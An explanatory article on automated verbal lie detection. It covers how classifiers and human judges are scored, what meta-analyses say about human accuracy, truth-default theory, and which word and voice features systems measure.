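# Automated verbal lie detection: how AI compares with human judges, and whether transparency costs accuracy

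## What automated verbal lie detection is and how it is scored

Automated verbal lie detection uses software to classify what a person has written or said as truthful or deceptive. The software analyzes the words and, when there is a recording, sometimes also the speaker's delivery. Psychologists and computer scientists have studied it for use in police interviews, airport screening, and the detection of financial fraud and fake online reviews. Early systems counted words from ready-made dictionaries. Later ones use neural networks and, since about 2022, large language models like those behind chatbots.

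Much of the interest in automated verbal lie detection comes from how poorly people detect lies unaided. They are right about 54% of the time, as Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer note in *I Told You So!* (2026), while chance is 50%. In *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), Loconte, Festor and colleagues pooled the results of 3,653 computer models and found an accuracy of 74.4%. That looks like a large gain, but its value depends on whether the programs are really better than people at telling lies from truths, or whether their scores reflect something else about the test statements. It also depends on whether a detector has to give up accuracy to be understandable to the people who rely on it and the people it accuses.

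### What counts as a lie

Philosophers don't all agree on a definition of lying. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), the most widely accepted definition is that a person lies when they tell someone else something they believe is false, present it as true, and intend it to be believed. Under this definition, a statement can be a lie even if it turns out to be true.

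On this definition, a person can say something false without lying. *Can Factual Statements be Deceptive?* (2024) gives the example of someone who firmly believes that the Earth is flat and argues for it with no intention to deceive. A person can also lie by saying something that turns out to be true. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta believes that Gris is with his cousins and, to mislead the guards, sends them to the cemetery, where Gris happens to be.

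The definition also leaves out some things that most people would call dishonest, such as what philosophers call a palter, a true statement used to mislead. For example, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but doesn't mention their date the night before. Some philosophers would still count this as a lie. Researchers who study automated detection tend to use the term "deception" and to distinguish less finely between these cases. Loconte and colleagues included studies of omissions and of embedded lies (false parts of otherwise true accounts), though nearly two thirds of the reports they found dealt with outright fabrication.

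Unlike a fact-checking program, which can compare a statement with the world, a lie detector would have to compare it with what the author believes, and that belief isn't in the text. Velutharambath, Sassenberg and Klinger (2025) argue in *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* that factual accuracy and the intent to deceive vary independently, so a system that treats them as the same thing risks getting both wrong. A detector therefore has to work indirectly, by assuming that people who are lying choose or deliver their words differently, on average, from people who are not. Researchers call a property that differs in this way a cue, and the usual example is the amount of detail in a statement.

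### How it differs from the polygraph and from reading faces

The polygraph depends on a different assumption, that lying produces measurable changes in the body. It records heart rate, breathing, blood pressure and the electrical response of the skin while an examiner asks questions, and the examiner then infers from the charts whether the person was lying. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), a review by a committee of scientists for the US government, describes the theory that lying causes psychological arousal, which causes the bodily changes. But fear of a false accusation, or anxiety about the test, can cause the same changes in someone who is telling the truth.

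People across the world expect liars to avoid eye contact, shift about and look nervous. Bogaard and colleagues count these nonverbal cues among the poor indicators of lying. They find more promise in what a person says, including how detailed and coherent the account is and whether it contradicts itself. *Unraveling the Misconception About Deception and Nervous Behavior* describes a meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of earlier studies) that is consistent with this. Observers who could only hear the speaker were 63% accurate, compared with 52% for those who could only see the speaker.

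Voice is only sometimes counted as part of verbal lie detection. The National Research Council groups voice quality with facial expression as an aspect of demeanor. Loconte and colleagues excluded vocal signals from their review, so their 74.4% figure covers only words. Other researchers give a classifier both the transcript and the audio, which is verbal lie detection in the broad sense.

### From statements to a verdict

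A classifier is a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new statements into truthful and deceptive. Building one takes four steps.

Automated verbal lie detection starts with labelled statements. In *Automated verbal credibility assessment of intentions*, participants wrote online about their plans for the coming weekend. Some were told to tell the truth and others to lie, and their statements were labelled accordingly. The independent basis for a label is called the ground truth, and its quality varies a good deal. If participants describe a video that the researchers have also seen, or take part in a mock crime, the researchers can check each statement against what happened. With weekend plans, they mostly have to trust that people did as they were told. Velutharambath and colleagues asked participants to argue for a given claim and report whether they believed it, and labelled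 an argument deceptive when it conflicted with the participant's reported belief. Some datasets take their labels from court decisions or raters' impressions, so the "lies" in them are statements that someone else judged to be lies.

Next, software turns each statement into a row of numbers called features. A simple set might include the number of words, the share of them that are first-person pronouns, and a count of the places and times mentioned. An embedding is a longer list of numbers, learned by a neural network, that represents the meaning of a text. Unlike a count of place names, the individual numbers in an embedding have no plain meaning, which affects whether anyone can understand the verdict.

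The next step is to train a model on the labeled statements. Logistic regression, an old and still common method, multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the total into a score between 0 and 1. A higher score means that the statement is more likely to be a lie. Training searches for the weights whose scores best fit the labels. If the lies in the collection tend to mention fewer places, and no other feature accounts for the difference, the weight on places is negative, so each extra place name lowers the score. Because the procedure is not specific to lying, training would also pick up any other difference between the two groups of statements that happened to line up with the labels.

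Last, the researchers run the classifier on statements that played no part in training and compare its verdicts with the labels.

A researcher can ask a general language model whether the person who wrote a statement is lying, without first training the model for the task. The researcher then uses the labelled statements only to score the model's answers.

### What the scores count

Suppose a classifier has scored 100 lies and 100 truths, and the scores fall into low, middle and high bands. Two judges use these scores. The lenient judge calls a statement a lie only if its score is in the high band, while the strict judge also counts the middle band as lies. The numbers in this table are invented.

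| Deception score | Lies | Truths | Lenient judge's verdict | Strict judge's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 50 | 10 | lie | lie |
| Middle | 40 | 40 | truth | lie |
| Low | 10 | 50 | truth | truth |

Accuracy is the share of all statements that a judge gets right. Of the 100 lies and 100 truths, the lenient judge catches 50 lies and clears 90 truths, which makes 140 correct verdicts out of 200, or 70%. The strict judge catches 90 lies and clears 50 truths, which is also 70%. Accuracy alone therefore doesn't show how often a judge accuses truthful people, which is 10 times in 100 for the lenient judge and 50 times in 100 for the strict one.

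Careful studies therefore report accuracy on lies and accuracy on truths separately. Sensitivity, the share of lies caught, is 50% for the lenient judge and 90% for the strict one. Specificity, the share of truths judged truthful, is 90% for the lenient judge and 50% for the strict one.

Truth bias is the tendency to judge statements truthful more often than the evidence warrants. *Reasoning Isn't Enough* (2025) gives the usual measure, the percentage of statements judged truthful, and counts anything above 50% as truth bias. The lenient judge calls 140 of the 200 statements truthful, or 70%. The strict judge calls 60 truthful, or 30%, which is the opposite, a lie bias. The 50% threshold makes sense here because half of the statements are lies. If nine in ten statements were true, a judge who believed 80% of them would be somewhat suspicious.

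The two judges differ only in their cutoff, the score at which a statement counts as a lie. The National Research Council illustrates the same point with two cutoffs on one polygraph test. The "friendly" cutoff catches 50% of liars and wrongly flags 12% of truthful people, while the "suspicious" one catches 88% and wrongly flags 50%. With equal numbers of liars and truth-tellers, both are correct 69% of the time. The council calls the choice between them a policy decision that should depend on which mistake does more harm. In practice, people may make this choice without noticing. The council cites a 1981 experiment in which six experienced interpreters rated the same 30 polygraph charts on a scale of confidence that the person was guilty. If all six had used the same point on the scale as their cutoff, the share of innocent people accused would have ranged from 27% to 76%, depending on the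 interpreter.

Because the cutoff has so much influence, researchers also want a score that doesn't depend on it, and the common one is the area under the curve. This curve plots the share of lies caught against the share of truths wrongly flagged as lies, with a point for every possible cutoff. The area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen lie has a higher deception score than a randomly chosen truth, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Google's *Classification*, a lesson on building classifiers, gives the same interpretation for classifiers of any kind.

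The table gives 100 × 100 = 10,000 ways to pair a lie with a truth. In 6,500 of these pairs the lie is in the higher band, in 900 the truth is, and in 2,600 both are in the same band. Ties count as half, so the area is (6,500 + 1,300) / 10,000 = 0.78. The area is the same for both judges because they have the same scores.

The 0.78 is how often a judge would pick the liar from a pair known to contain exactly one. That is easier than ruling on a single statement, which both judges get right 70% of the time. For a test with an area of 0.8, the National Research Council calculates that a cutoff equally accurate for liars and truth-tellers classifies 72.5% of each group correctly, assuming the scores in each group follow a bell curve.

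Accuracy has a further weakness, which is that it depends on how common lies are. Where nine statements in ten are true, a program that calls everything true is 90% accurate and has detected nothing. This is a real problem in the literature. For datasets in which one class made up 90% of the statements, Loconte and colleagues estimated the average accuracy of the models at 83.6%, below what that empty rule would score. They adjusted their pooled 74.4% to a balance of half lies and half truths, and that makes 50% the right comparison for it. (When lies are rare, false accusations can also come to outnumber the lies caught.)

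### Which statements the test uses

A score also depends on which statements the researchers tested. *Being accurate about accuracy in verbal deception detection* (Kleinberg, Arntz and Verschuere, 2019) explains the options using the example of a study of 50 truthful and 50 deceptive statements.

The researchers could train a classifier on all 100 statements and then test it on the same 100. This inflates the measured accuracy, because the weights have been fitted to chance features of those statements. Kleinberg and colleagues simulated the worst case, using 19 measurements unrelated to lying and a sample of 40 people, and the apparent accuracy reached 84%. They also found the effect in real data, using Scientific Content Analysis, a method of judging written statements that is popular with practitioners but heavily criticised by researchers. It scored 61.5% when the same statements were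 used for fitting and testing, but 51.3%, no better than chance, when each statement was left out of the fitting used to judge it.

The simplest remedy is to hold out a random part of the collection, train on the rest and test on the held-out part.

Cross-validation makes fuller use of a small collection of statements. In the ten-fold version, the researchers divide the 100 statements into ten groups, each with five lies and five truths. They train on nine groups and test on the tenth, repeat this until they have tested on every group once, and average the ten results.

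Independent data are statements from a separate collection, ideally gathered after the classifier is fixed. Testing on them is the closest of the four tests to real use, where the statements are always new, and the only one that can expose a flaw in how the original statements were collected. If researchers gathered the lies in one way and the truths in another, that difference is present in the training data, the held-out data and every fold of a cross-validation. A classifier that had learned the difference instead of anything about lying would easily score well on held-out data and in cross-validation. Of the 6,136 models in the review by Loconte and colleagues, just under half were scored by cross-validation, about a quarter on held-out data, and 24% on an independent sample.

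## How well people tell lies from truths

The 54% figure for human accuracy comes from a meta-analysis by Bond and DePaulo (2006), *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, which pooled 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged 6,651 statements from 4,435 speakers. In a typical experiment, 41 people each judged 16 statements by 16 different strangers. A statement lasted a little under a minute, and most judges watched it on video with sound and decided on the spot. Bond and DePaulo excluded studies in which the judges had training, polygraph charts or a system for scoring what the speaker said. The 54% therefore describes people without such help, and a machine that exceeds it is not necessarily more accurate than a person using a good method.

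### People without help

The judges were right about 61% of the truths and 47% of the lies, so they did slightly worse than chance on the lies. They also showed a truth bias, calling about 56% of all statements truthful.

This bias explains little of the low overall score, because a different cutoff between lies and truths would hardly have helped. Bond and DePaulo estimated how far apart lies and truths seemed to the judges, and calculated that an unbiased judge with the same ability to tell them apart would be right 54.8% of the time. That corresponds to an area under the curve of about 0.57.

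The result also varies little between studies. Average accuracy in single groups of judges ranged from 31% to 73%, but the averages varied widely only where there were few judgments, as chance would produce. After Bond and DePaulo allowed for sampling error, the standard deviation between studies was only about 4.5 percentage points.

Much of the software in this field reads only text, and human judges don't seem to be at much of a disadvantage when they do the same. In experiments that compared formats directly, people who read a transcript did better than people who watched silent video, and about as well as people who could hear the speaker. Across the whole literature, judges were right 50.5% of the time with silent video, 53% with audio alone, and 54% with both. The gap between audio and silent video is much smaller here than in the meta-analysis mentioned earlier, but it is in the same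 direction.

Professional experience doesn't help much either. In 19 studies where both groups judged the same statements, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges, psychiatrists and auditors, were no more accurate than people without that experience. Aamodt and Custer (2006), in *Who Can Best Catch a Liar?*, reached the same conclusion from 108 studies with 16,537 participants. They also found no significant relation between accuracy and age, education, gender or confidence. There may not be a small group of gifted lie detectors, either. According to Science News' *Lie defectives*, Bond and DePaulo later found that the best individual score, about 75%, was no higher than the best score expected if that many people had guessed.

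Critics have long objected that people in laboratories tell trivial lies with nothing at stake, and Bond and DePaulo's evidence on whether this matters is mixed. In experiments that gave only some speakers a reason to want to be believed, judges could tell the motivated speakers' lies from their truths somewhat more easily. Across the literature as a whole, though, accuracy was about 53% to 54% whether or not the speakers had a special motive. Motivated speakers also seemed less honest, whether they were lying or telling the truth, which is worrying for police interviews, where an innocent suspect badly wants to be believed.

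### Wrong cues or weak cues

Researchers have offered two explanations for these results. One is that people look for the wrong signs of lying. The other is that lies and truths differ very little.

Surveys of people's beliefs seem to support the first explanation. In a study of 58 countries, the most frequently reported belief about lying in 51 of them was a link with the speaker's gaze, yet looking away is not a valid sign of lying. But people may not act on what they tell a survey, so Hartwig and Bond (2011), in *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, examined which cues correlated with judgments that someone was lying. Eye contact correlated only weakly (−.15, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one). The correlations were much stronger for whether the speaker seemed competent (−.59) and whether the account seemed to contradict itself (.49). Judges also suspected people who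 gave few details (−.37), with some basis, since liars do give fewer (−.20).

The same pattern held across the 57 cues for which Hartwig and Bond had correlations with both the judges' verdicts and actual lying. The cues that swayed the judges tended to be ones that did accompany lying, but the judges read too much into them. A cue's correlation with the verdicts averaged about .25, ignoring its sign, while its correlation with actual lying averaged .09.

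Hartwig and Bond then put the two explanations into one equation. They used the lens model, which psychologists also apply to judgments such as a doctor's diagnosis or a manager's choice of job candidate. It treats accuracy, here the correlation between lying and being judged a liar, as the product of three numbers:

accuracy = strength of the cues × consistency of the judges × match between the two

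.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The first number measures how well a statistical formula can predict lying from several cues at once. The second measures how well a formula can predict the judges' verdicts from cues, and it is low if judges use the cues erratically. The third is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions. It would be low if judges relied on the wrong cues, but it is .93, which is close to perfect.

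By this equation, teaching people exactly the right cues would raise the match to 1 but accuracy only from .21 to .23. Making them perfectly consistent would raise accuracy to about .33. Both improvements together would raise it to .36, the most the information in the cues allows. A program applies its rule the same way every time, so it should be more consistent than people, but to get past .36 it would need better cues than the ones people have measured by hand. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analytic estimate that combining several cues effectively could give up to about 68% accuracy.

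The .93 is uncertain because Hartwig and Bond couldn't measure it directly. They calculated it from the other three numbers, assuming that the errors of the two formulas are unrelated. If those errors are as closely related as they are in research on other kinds of judgment, the match falls to between .73 and .86. Wrong cues could then reduce accuracy more, but weak cues would still limit it most.

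Some researchers still give more weight to false beliefs about how liars behave. Stel and colleagues (2020), in *The Limits of Conscious Deception Detection*, argue that distrust makes people think harder about whether someone is lying, and so rely more on those beliefs. Levine (2021), in *Distrust, False Cues, and Below-Chance Deception Detection Accuracy*, replies that most false cues are useless, so people who rely on them are only guessing. People would do worse than chance only if they relied on cues that point the wrong way, and such cues are rare.

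Knowing the right cues also helps only a little in practice. Bogaard and colleagues found that people with more accurate beliefs about verbal cues rated truthful statements as slightly more credible but were no better at recognizing lies.

Specialists now largely agree on which cues deserve attention. *Theory-Guided Deception Detection* (Markowitz and Levine, 2026) cites Luke and colleagues' 2025 survey of deception researchers. The amount of detail was the most widely accepted and best supported cue. The researchers surveyed had a low opinion of leakage, the theory that hidden emotions escape through brief facial expressions and other involuntary signs.

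### Why people believe each other

Timothy Levine, a communication researcher at the University of Oklahoma, considers the truth bias a good policy. According to Levine's truth-default theory, people believe what others tell them unless something triggers suspicion, such as an obvious motive to lie, a contradiction, or a warning from someone else. Normally, the possibility of a lie doesn't occur to them. Levine first took the bias for lazy thinking, after a 1990 experiment in which even judges with strong reasons for suspicion were too trusting. Levine later abandoned that view and replaced "bias" with "default" in the theory's name.

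Two arguments support the policy. The first is that communication couldn't work without it. In IAI's *When to believe lies*, Levine argues that if people had to assess the truth of every piece of information they received, they would bog down in uncertainty. The second is that most people are honest most of the time. Levine cites research on lying in America which found that a few prolific liars tell most of the lies, so the average number of lies per day is a poor measure of how often a typical person lies.

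The advantage of this policy doesn't show in laboratory tests, because they contain far more lies than ordinary conversation. In 343 of the 384 groups of judges that Bond and DePaulo analyzed, exactly half of the statements were lies. The typical judge, who is right about 61% of truths and 47% of lies, would score 54% in such a test but 60% where nine in ten statements were true. A suspicious judge with these two figures reversed would also score 54% in the laboratory, but only 48% where nine in ten statements were true. Levine uses the term "veracity effect" for the dependence of accuracy on whether a statement is true. In *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025), Levine and Serota reanalyze Bond and DePaulo's data with this effect and the even split in mind.

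Truth-default theory shows that 54% accuracy is a poor measure of how well people manage in everyday life. But people are still not good at catching lies, which is what an insurer or a detective needs to do.

The experiments also take away the means by which people usually discover lies. Bond and DePaulo point out that when people describe how they found out about a lie, they rarely mention how the liar behaved at the time. They talk about physical evidence or what someone else told them, often days, weeks or months later. Markowitz and Levine regard evidence and confessions as the two best ways to detect deception, and a test that consists only of statements offers neither. (A text classifier usually has to do without them as well, so in this respect the comparison with unaided people is fair.)

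*Lie–truth judgments* (Levine and Street, 2024) compares the theory that people believe by default with a rival, the adaptive lie detector account, in which people weigh whatever information they have by how useful they think it is. On this account, people reach a verdict of "lie" by the same process as a verdict of "truth", without needing a trigger. Bond and DePaulo suggest a social reason for the bias toward belief. Calling a statement a lie implies that the speaker is a liar, and people hesitate to make such a serious accusation. This hesitation also matters when a machine recommends the accusation.

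### People with a method

Training has often tried to improve on unaided judgment by teaching people many cues. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States spent $900 million on a program that trained airport staff to screen passengers for 92 cues. Another system, the Aberdeen Report Judgement Scales, has 52 cues and takes three weeks to learn. In *The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection*, Verschuere, Lin and colleagues (2023) say such training has limited benefits because most of the cues are weak and people struggle to combine many conflicting cues into one verdict.

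Scoring a transcript has worked better. In Criteria-Based Content Analysis, a trained coder checks a statement for features thought to be more common in accounts of real events, such as rich detail, unexpected complications and admissions of forgetting. In Reality Monitoring, which is based on memory research, coders look for what the speaker saw and heard and for where and when things happened, on the theory that memories of real events contain more of these details than invented accounts do. Loconte and colleagues put the accuracy of both methods at about 70%.

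Interviewers can also try to increase the difference between liars and truth-tellers. Making up a story and keeping it consistent presumably takes more effort than remembering one, so interviewers add to the mental load, ask questions the person couldn't have prepared for, or encourage the person to say more. Loconte and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found 71% accuracy for such interviews, against 56% for standard ones. But the advantage may be much smaller. Verschuere and colleagues cite a more recent estimate of 60%, which drops to 55% after a correction for publication bias, the tendency of journals to publish successes more readily than failures.

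Many of the accuracy figures for aided judgment also have the flaw that inflated the figures for Scientific Content Analysis. Researchers chose the weights or the cutoff using the same statements on which they measured accuracy. The more cues a method has, the more this can inflate its score.

Verschuere and colleagues told people to judge only how detailed a statement was, and tested this rule in nine studies. The first three used 64 alibis written by students. Half of the students had just acted out the theft of an exam and pretended to have spent that time on campus like anyone else. In the second and third studies, which had 338 participants in total, people who rated truthfulness by any signs they liked gave the truths an average of 27 and the lies 25, on a scale from −100 to 100. Those who rated only detail gave the truths 37 and the lies 15.

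To turn these ratings into verdicts, the researchers averaged them for each alibi, found the best cutoff in one study and applied it to the other. Judgments of detail were 65% to 67% accurate, and unguided judgments were 50% to 52% accurate. This check is stricter than those in most research on aided judgment, but both studies used the same 64 alibis, so it did not test the cutoffs on new statements. The figures are also based on a group's averaged ratings, which tend to be more accurate than one person's.

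Later studies came closer to real use. In one, four interviewers questioned 44 people face to face, scored each account's detail from 0 to 10, and believed accounts that scored 6 or more. They correctly judged 91% of the truth-tellers and 67% of the liars, or 79% overall, though that figure is rough with so few people. In another study, people who judged only how much the speaker looked away could barely tell lies from truths, so the detail rule doesn't work just because it is simple.

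In the last two studies, people decided for themselves whether each statement was true or a lie. Those who used only detail were right 59% and 66% of the time, compared with 54% and 59% for those who also considered three other cues. Zickfeld and Elbæk (2025), in *A comment on "The use-the-best heuristic facilitates deception detection"*, repeated this comparison with 549 new participants. People given an explicit rule for turning the detail score into a verdict were 67% accurate, while those who used four cues were 64% accurate. Without the rule, people who judged only detail did slightly worse than the four-cue group, at 62%. So it's doubtful that one cue is much better than four, and a good part of the benefit may come from having a fixed cutoff. That would fit Hartwig and Bond's equation, in which inconsistency reduces judges' accuracy more than choosing the wrong cues does.

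Detail is a fairly weak cue on average, but these judges did well with it, probably because the truthful and deceptive statements differed more in detail than usual. For a study in German, Verschuere and colleagues used interviews in which coders had counted an average of 38 details in the truthful accounts and 26 in the deceptive ones. Relative to the spread of the counts, that difference is more than twice the average in earlier research. Truth-tellers in these experiments had just done something specific and were willing to describe it. Judging by detail should work less well when an honest person has little to report, or when a liar knows about the rule and adds invented details.

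How much better a program is than people therefore depends on which people it is compared with. The pooled accuracy of computer models, 74.4%, is 20 percentage points above that of unaided judges but only about 4 above that of coders who use an established method, and the coders' figure is probably too high. These figures come from different sets of statements. Classifiers also learn from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, often from the same collection as the test, while an unaided judge typically starts without having seen one. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (Loconte, Monaro and colleagues, 2025), untrained judges, experts and classifiers all assessed the same interview transcripts. Untrained judges were right 54.7% of the time, experts 59.4%, and classifiers between 69% and 77%.

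## What the systems measure in words and voices

Weak cues are the main limit on how well people detect lies, and most programs start from the same cues. Researchers take a difference that psychologists expect between liars and truth-tellers and measure it by something a computer can count, such as how often a person writes "I". This can fail because liars don't behave as expected or because the count doesn't capture the behavior.

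### Why liars might talk differently

One theory holds that lying takes more mental effort than telling the truth, because a liar has to make up a story, hold back the truth and watch whether the listener is convinced. With less attention to spare, the liar should say less, repeat words more and use simpler sentences. Researchers therefore count the words in a statement and calculate its type-token ratio, which is the number of different words divided by the total. They also count "exclusive" words such as "but", "except" and "without", which should be rarer in lies because using them means keeping track of what didn't happen as well as what did. Simple action verbs such as "walked" and "went" should be more common in lies because they are easy to string together.

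Liars may also want to distance themselves from what they are saying, because they feel guilty or have no personal stake in an invented claim. If so, they should say "I" less and talk more about other people, which the systems measure by the shares of first-person and third-person pronouns. Guilt and fear might also lead liars to use more words for negative emotions.

Reality Monitoring, the memory-based method that coders apply by hand, has eight criteria. In *Detecting Deception Through Linguistic Cues*, Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues (2025) turned five of them into counts of words about time, space, the senses, emotions and thinking. They left out vividness, realism and whether a reader could reconstruct the event, because no list of words corresponds to these. True accounts should contain more of all these words except thinking words, which are supposed to indicate that someone reasoned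 out the event rather than experienced it.

That last prediction is disputed. Hauch (2015), in *Meta-analyses on the detection of deception with linguistic and verbal content cues*, argues for the opposite, because people recalling a real event often explain how they remember it. A witness might say she is sure of the date because it was the day before a birthday. In Hauch's pooled results, truth-tellers did use slightly more words of this kind.

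The verifiability approach is based on the idea that liars include details to sound convincing but prefer ones that nobody can check, because a checkable detail might expose the lie. As Velutharambath and colleagues describe it, truthful statements should contain more specific names, places and times, while lies should contain more vague claims and irrelevant detail. Software can't tell whether a detail is checkable, so it counts names, places and times instead.

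These theories sometimes contradict each other. If lying takes effort, action verbs should be more common in lies. But Hauch infers from Reality Monitoring that true accounts describe events more specifically, which would make action verbs less common in lies. A classifier can use a feature without anyone knowing which theory is right, as long as the difference between lies and true statements is in the same direction in the statements it learns from and the ones it judges.

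### The features on two invented accounts

Suppose two people say they went out for dinner on Saturday. One of them did:

"On Saturday I met Priya at Luigi's around seven. We wanted the window table, but it was already taken, so we sat near the kitchen and heard the cook's radio. I paid by card and caught the 10:15 bus home."

The other stayed in and made the evening up:

"I went out for dinner with a friend. We walked to a restaurant in town and I had pasta. The food was really nice and we both had a good time. Then I went home and went straight to bed."

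Each account has 40 words, so the counts are directly comparable.

| Feature | Theory | Should be higher in | True account | False account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | Mental effort | Truths | 34 | 29 |
| Exclusive words ("but") | Mental effort | Truths | 1 | 0 |
| Motion verbs ("went", "walked") | Mental effort | Lies | 0 | 4 |
| "I" | Distancing | Truths | 2 | 3 |
| Words for the senses ("heard") | Reality Monitoring | Truths | 1 | 0 |
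| Names, dates and times | Verifiability | Truths | 5 | 0 |

Five of the six features differ in the expected direction, which is far more consistent than real data. The exception is "I", which is more common in the lie. The type-token ratio is 0.85 for the true account and 0.73 for the false one, but these are comparable only because the accounts are the same length. Longer texts repeat more words, so comparing the ratios of a 40-word statement and a 400-word one would mostly measure the difference in length.

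The counts also miss things a reader would notice. "I paid by card" is probably the easiest detail to check, but it contains no name, date or time. If a program's dictionary lists "time" as a time word, "a good time" counts as a detail about when something happened. A liar who had eaten at Luigi's with Priya on some other Saturday could take all five specifics from that memory.

### From word counts to embeddings

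According to Hauch, the first study to use a computer to look for lies was in 1974, when Knapp, Hart and Dennis counted words with a mainframe program called TEXAN. The standard tool today is Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count (LIWC), which psychologists have also used to study personality and health. The 2001 version compares each word of a text with a dictionary of more than 2,000 words in 72 categories and calculates the percentage of the text's words that fall in each category.

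In 2003, Newman, Pennebaker and colleagues published the first major test of LIWC on lies, *Lying Words*. They collected 568 statements from 287 students in five experiments. In three, students gave both their real view on abortion and the opposite view, on video, typed or handwritten. In the fourth, they described people they liked and disliked, sometimes pretending to feel the opposite way. In the fifth, half of the students took a dollar from a book, and all the students denied taking one when questioned.

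The researchers left out the categories for subject matter, such as religion and death, because they wanted a profile of lying that would work on any topic. They tested a logistic regression on each of the five experiments after fitting it to the other four. Accuracy was 59%, 59% and 67% in the three abortion experiments, 53% for the descriptions of friends and 48% for the theft. Over all 568 statements, that comes to about 58%.

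Newman and colleagues then took the five categories that had been useful in more than one of these tests and combined them in a single formula:

score = 0.26 × first-person pronouns + 0.25 × third-person pronouns + 0.42 × exclusive words − 0.22 × negative emotion words − 0.26 × motion verbs

Each category enters the score as the number of standard deviations above or below that experiment's average, and a higher score means the statement is more likely to be true. Exclusive words have the largest weight. The weight on third-person pronouns contradicts the distancing theory, which predicts that liars use more of them, because these liars used fewer. Newman and colleagues suggest that the topic, abortion, explains this. A truth-teller might write about "she" and "her" in general, while a liar might mention a particular person to add concrete detail.

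The formula classified 61% of all the statements correctly, and 67% of those on abortion, where human readers managed 52%. Both of the formula's headline figures come from testing it on the same statements the researchers had fitted it to. In tests that left a whole experiment out of the fitting, accuracy on the abortion statements averaged 61%, still better than the readers. On the other two topics, the program was close to chance and had no advantage over them.

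LIWC's great strength is that anyone can see which words changed the score. But it ignores word order and context, so it still counts "good" in "the food wasn't good" as a positive emotion word.

It also misses specific details. Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues point out that its time and space categories cover general words such as "then" and "now", but not "Ibiza", "Monday" or "11am". To capture these, they added named-entity recognition, software that finds names of people, places and organizations, along with dates and times, and labels each by type. This picks up the kind of detail used in the verifiability approach, but doesn't show whether the detail is true or whether anyone could check it.

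Their study also gives some idea of how much accuracy is lost when automatic counts replace human judgment. They trained classifiers on 62 interview transcripts about real or invented holidays, using either the counts or experts' ratings of all eight Reality Monitoring criteria. The best classifier was right 57.1% of the time with the counts and 57.9% with the ratings. The difference is small, but even the experts' ratings did little to distinguish real holidays from invented ones in these transcripts.

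A program can also count each word, or each short run of words, separately instead of grouping words into categories. Researchers often give less weight to words that appear in almost every statement. Counting words separately preserves the exact wording, so a classifier can pick up differences that no theory predicted, but it can also pick up differences in topic. If the liars in a collection happened to write about restaurants and the truth-tellers about films, the classifier would treat "menu" as a sign of lying. This method also treats "cab" and "taxi" as unrelated, so the program can't apply what it learns about one to the other.

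Embeddings fix that problem. Words that appear in similar surroundings get similar numbers, so "cab" ends up close to "taxi". In newer models such as BERT, a language model from Google, the numbers for a word also depend on the rest of the sentence, and "good" is represented differently in "not good". Embeddings keep far more of the meaning than counts do, and also the topic. What they lose is readability. (In the review by Loconte and colleagues, the choice between all these representations changed accuracy by only about four percentage points.)

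### What a recording adds

Software can also measure how a person speaks. Pitch, or how high or low the voice is, depends on how fast the vocal folds vibrate. Programs also measure small irregularities in that vibration, which make a voice sound harsh or hoarse. Loudness comes from the energy in the sound wave. Other measures include speaking rate, pauses (including the delay before an answer), and hesitations such as "ums", false starts and repetitions.

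The mental effort theory predicts that liars speak more slowly, with more pauses and hesitations, because they are making up what they say as they talk. Stress might also raise the pitch and volume of their voices.

Researchers at Columbia University have built some of the main collections of recorded lies. In the largest, 340 people played a lying game in pairs. Each filled in a 24-item questionnaire about their own life and prepared false answers to a random half of the questions. They then answered the questions aloud while a partner behind a curtain listened and tried to guess which answers were lies. About half of the speakers had grown up speaking American English and the rest Mandarin, but everyone spoke English in the game.

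In *Acoustic-Prosodic Indicators of Deception and Trust in Interview Dialogues*, Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg compared eight voice measurements between true and false answers. Only two differed reliably across all speakers. An answer's peak pitch and peak loudness were higher when people lied, while average pitch and average loudness were about the same. With some 7,100 answers, even a tiny difference can be statistically reliable. Judging from the reported test results, the difference in peak pitch is only about a tenth of a standard deviation.

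Even these two cues didn't hold in every group. Peak pitch rose reliably among men and native Mandarin speakers, but not among women or native English speakers. The native Mandarin speakers showed no rise in loudness. They were also the only group whose speaking rate differed when they lied. They talked more slowly, perhaps because inventing an answer in a second language is especially hard. The partners tended to believe people who spoke fast, although liars overall spoke about as fast as truth-tellers.

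Levitan and colleagues then gave a classifier 384 measurements of each answer's sound, plus the speaker's gender and native language. It was right about 75% of the time, compared with 57% for the human partners. They divided the answers into training and test sets but don't mention keeping each speaker in only one set, so the classifier may partly have learned how these particular people lie. *Linguistic Cues to Deception and Perceived Deception in Interview Dialogues* (Levitan, Maredia and Hirschberg, 2018) reports nearly the same result on the same collection using people's words and personal traits. *Personality Factors in Human Deception Detection*, by Hirschberg, Enos and colleagues, reports that human listeners did worse than chance on average on an earlier collection, the Columbia-SRI-Colorado Corpus, and worse than the best program of the time.

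The eight measurements did not include pauses or hesitations. Hauch cites earlier meta-analyses in which liars took longer to start answering and made more speech errors, but describes the effects of vocal cues overall as unimpressive. Written transcripts lose most of this information. Newman and colleagues excluded words like "uh" and "umm", partly because their frequency depends on who transcribed the recording, and Loconte, Battaglini and colleagues removed false starts and repetitions before counting anything. Typing has rough equivalents of these delays and errors. In an experiment that Hauch describes, Derrick and colleagues secretly recorded keystrokes in a chat with an automated interviewer and found that liars took longer and used the backspace and delete keys slightly more.

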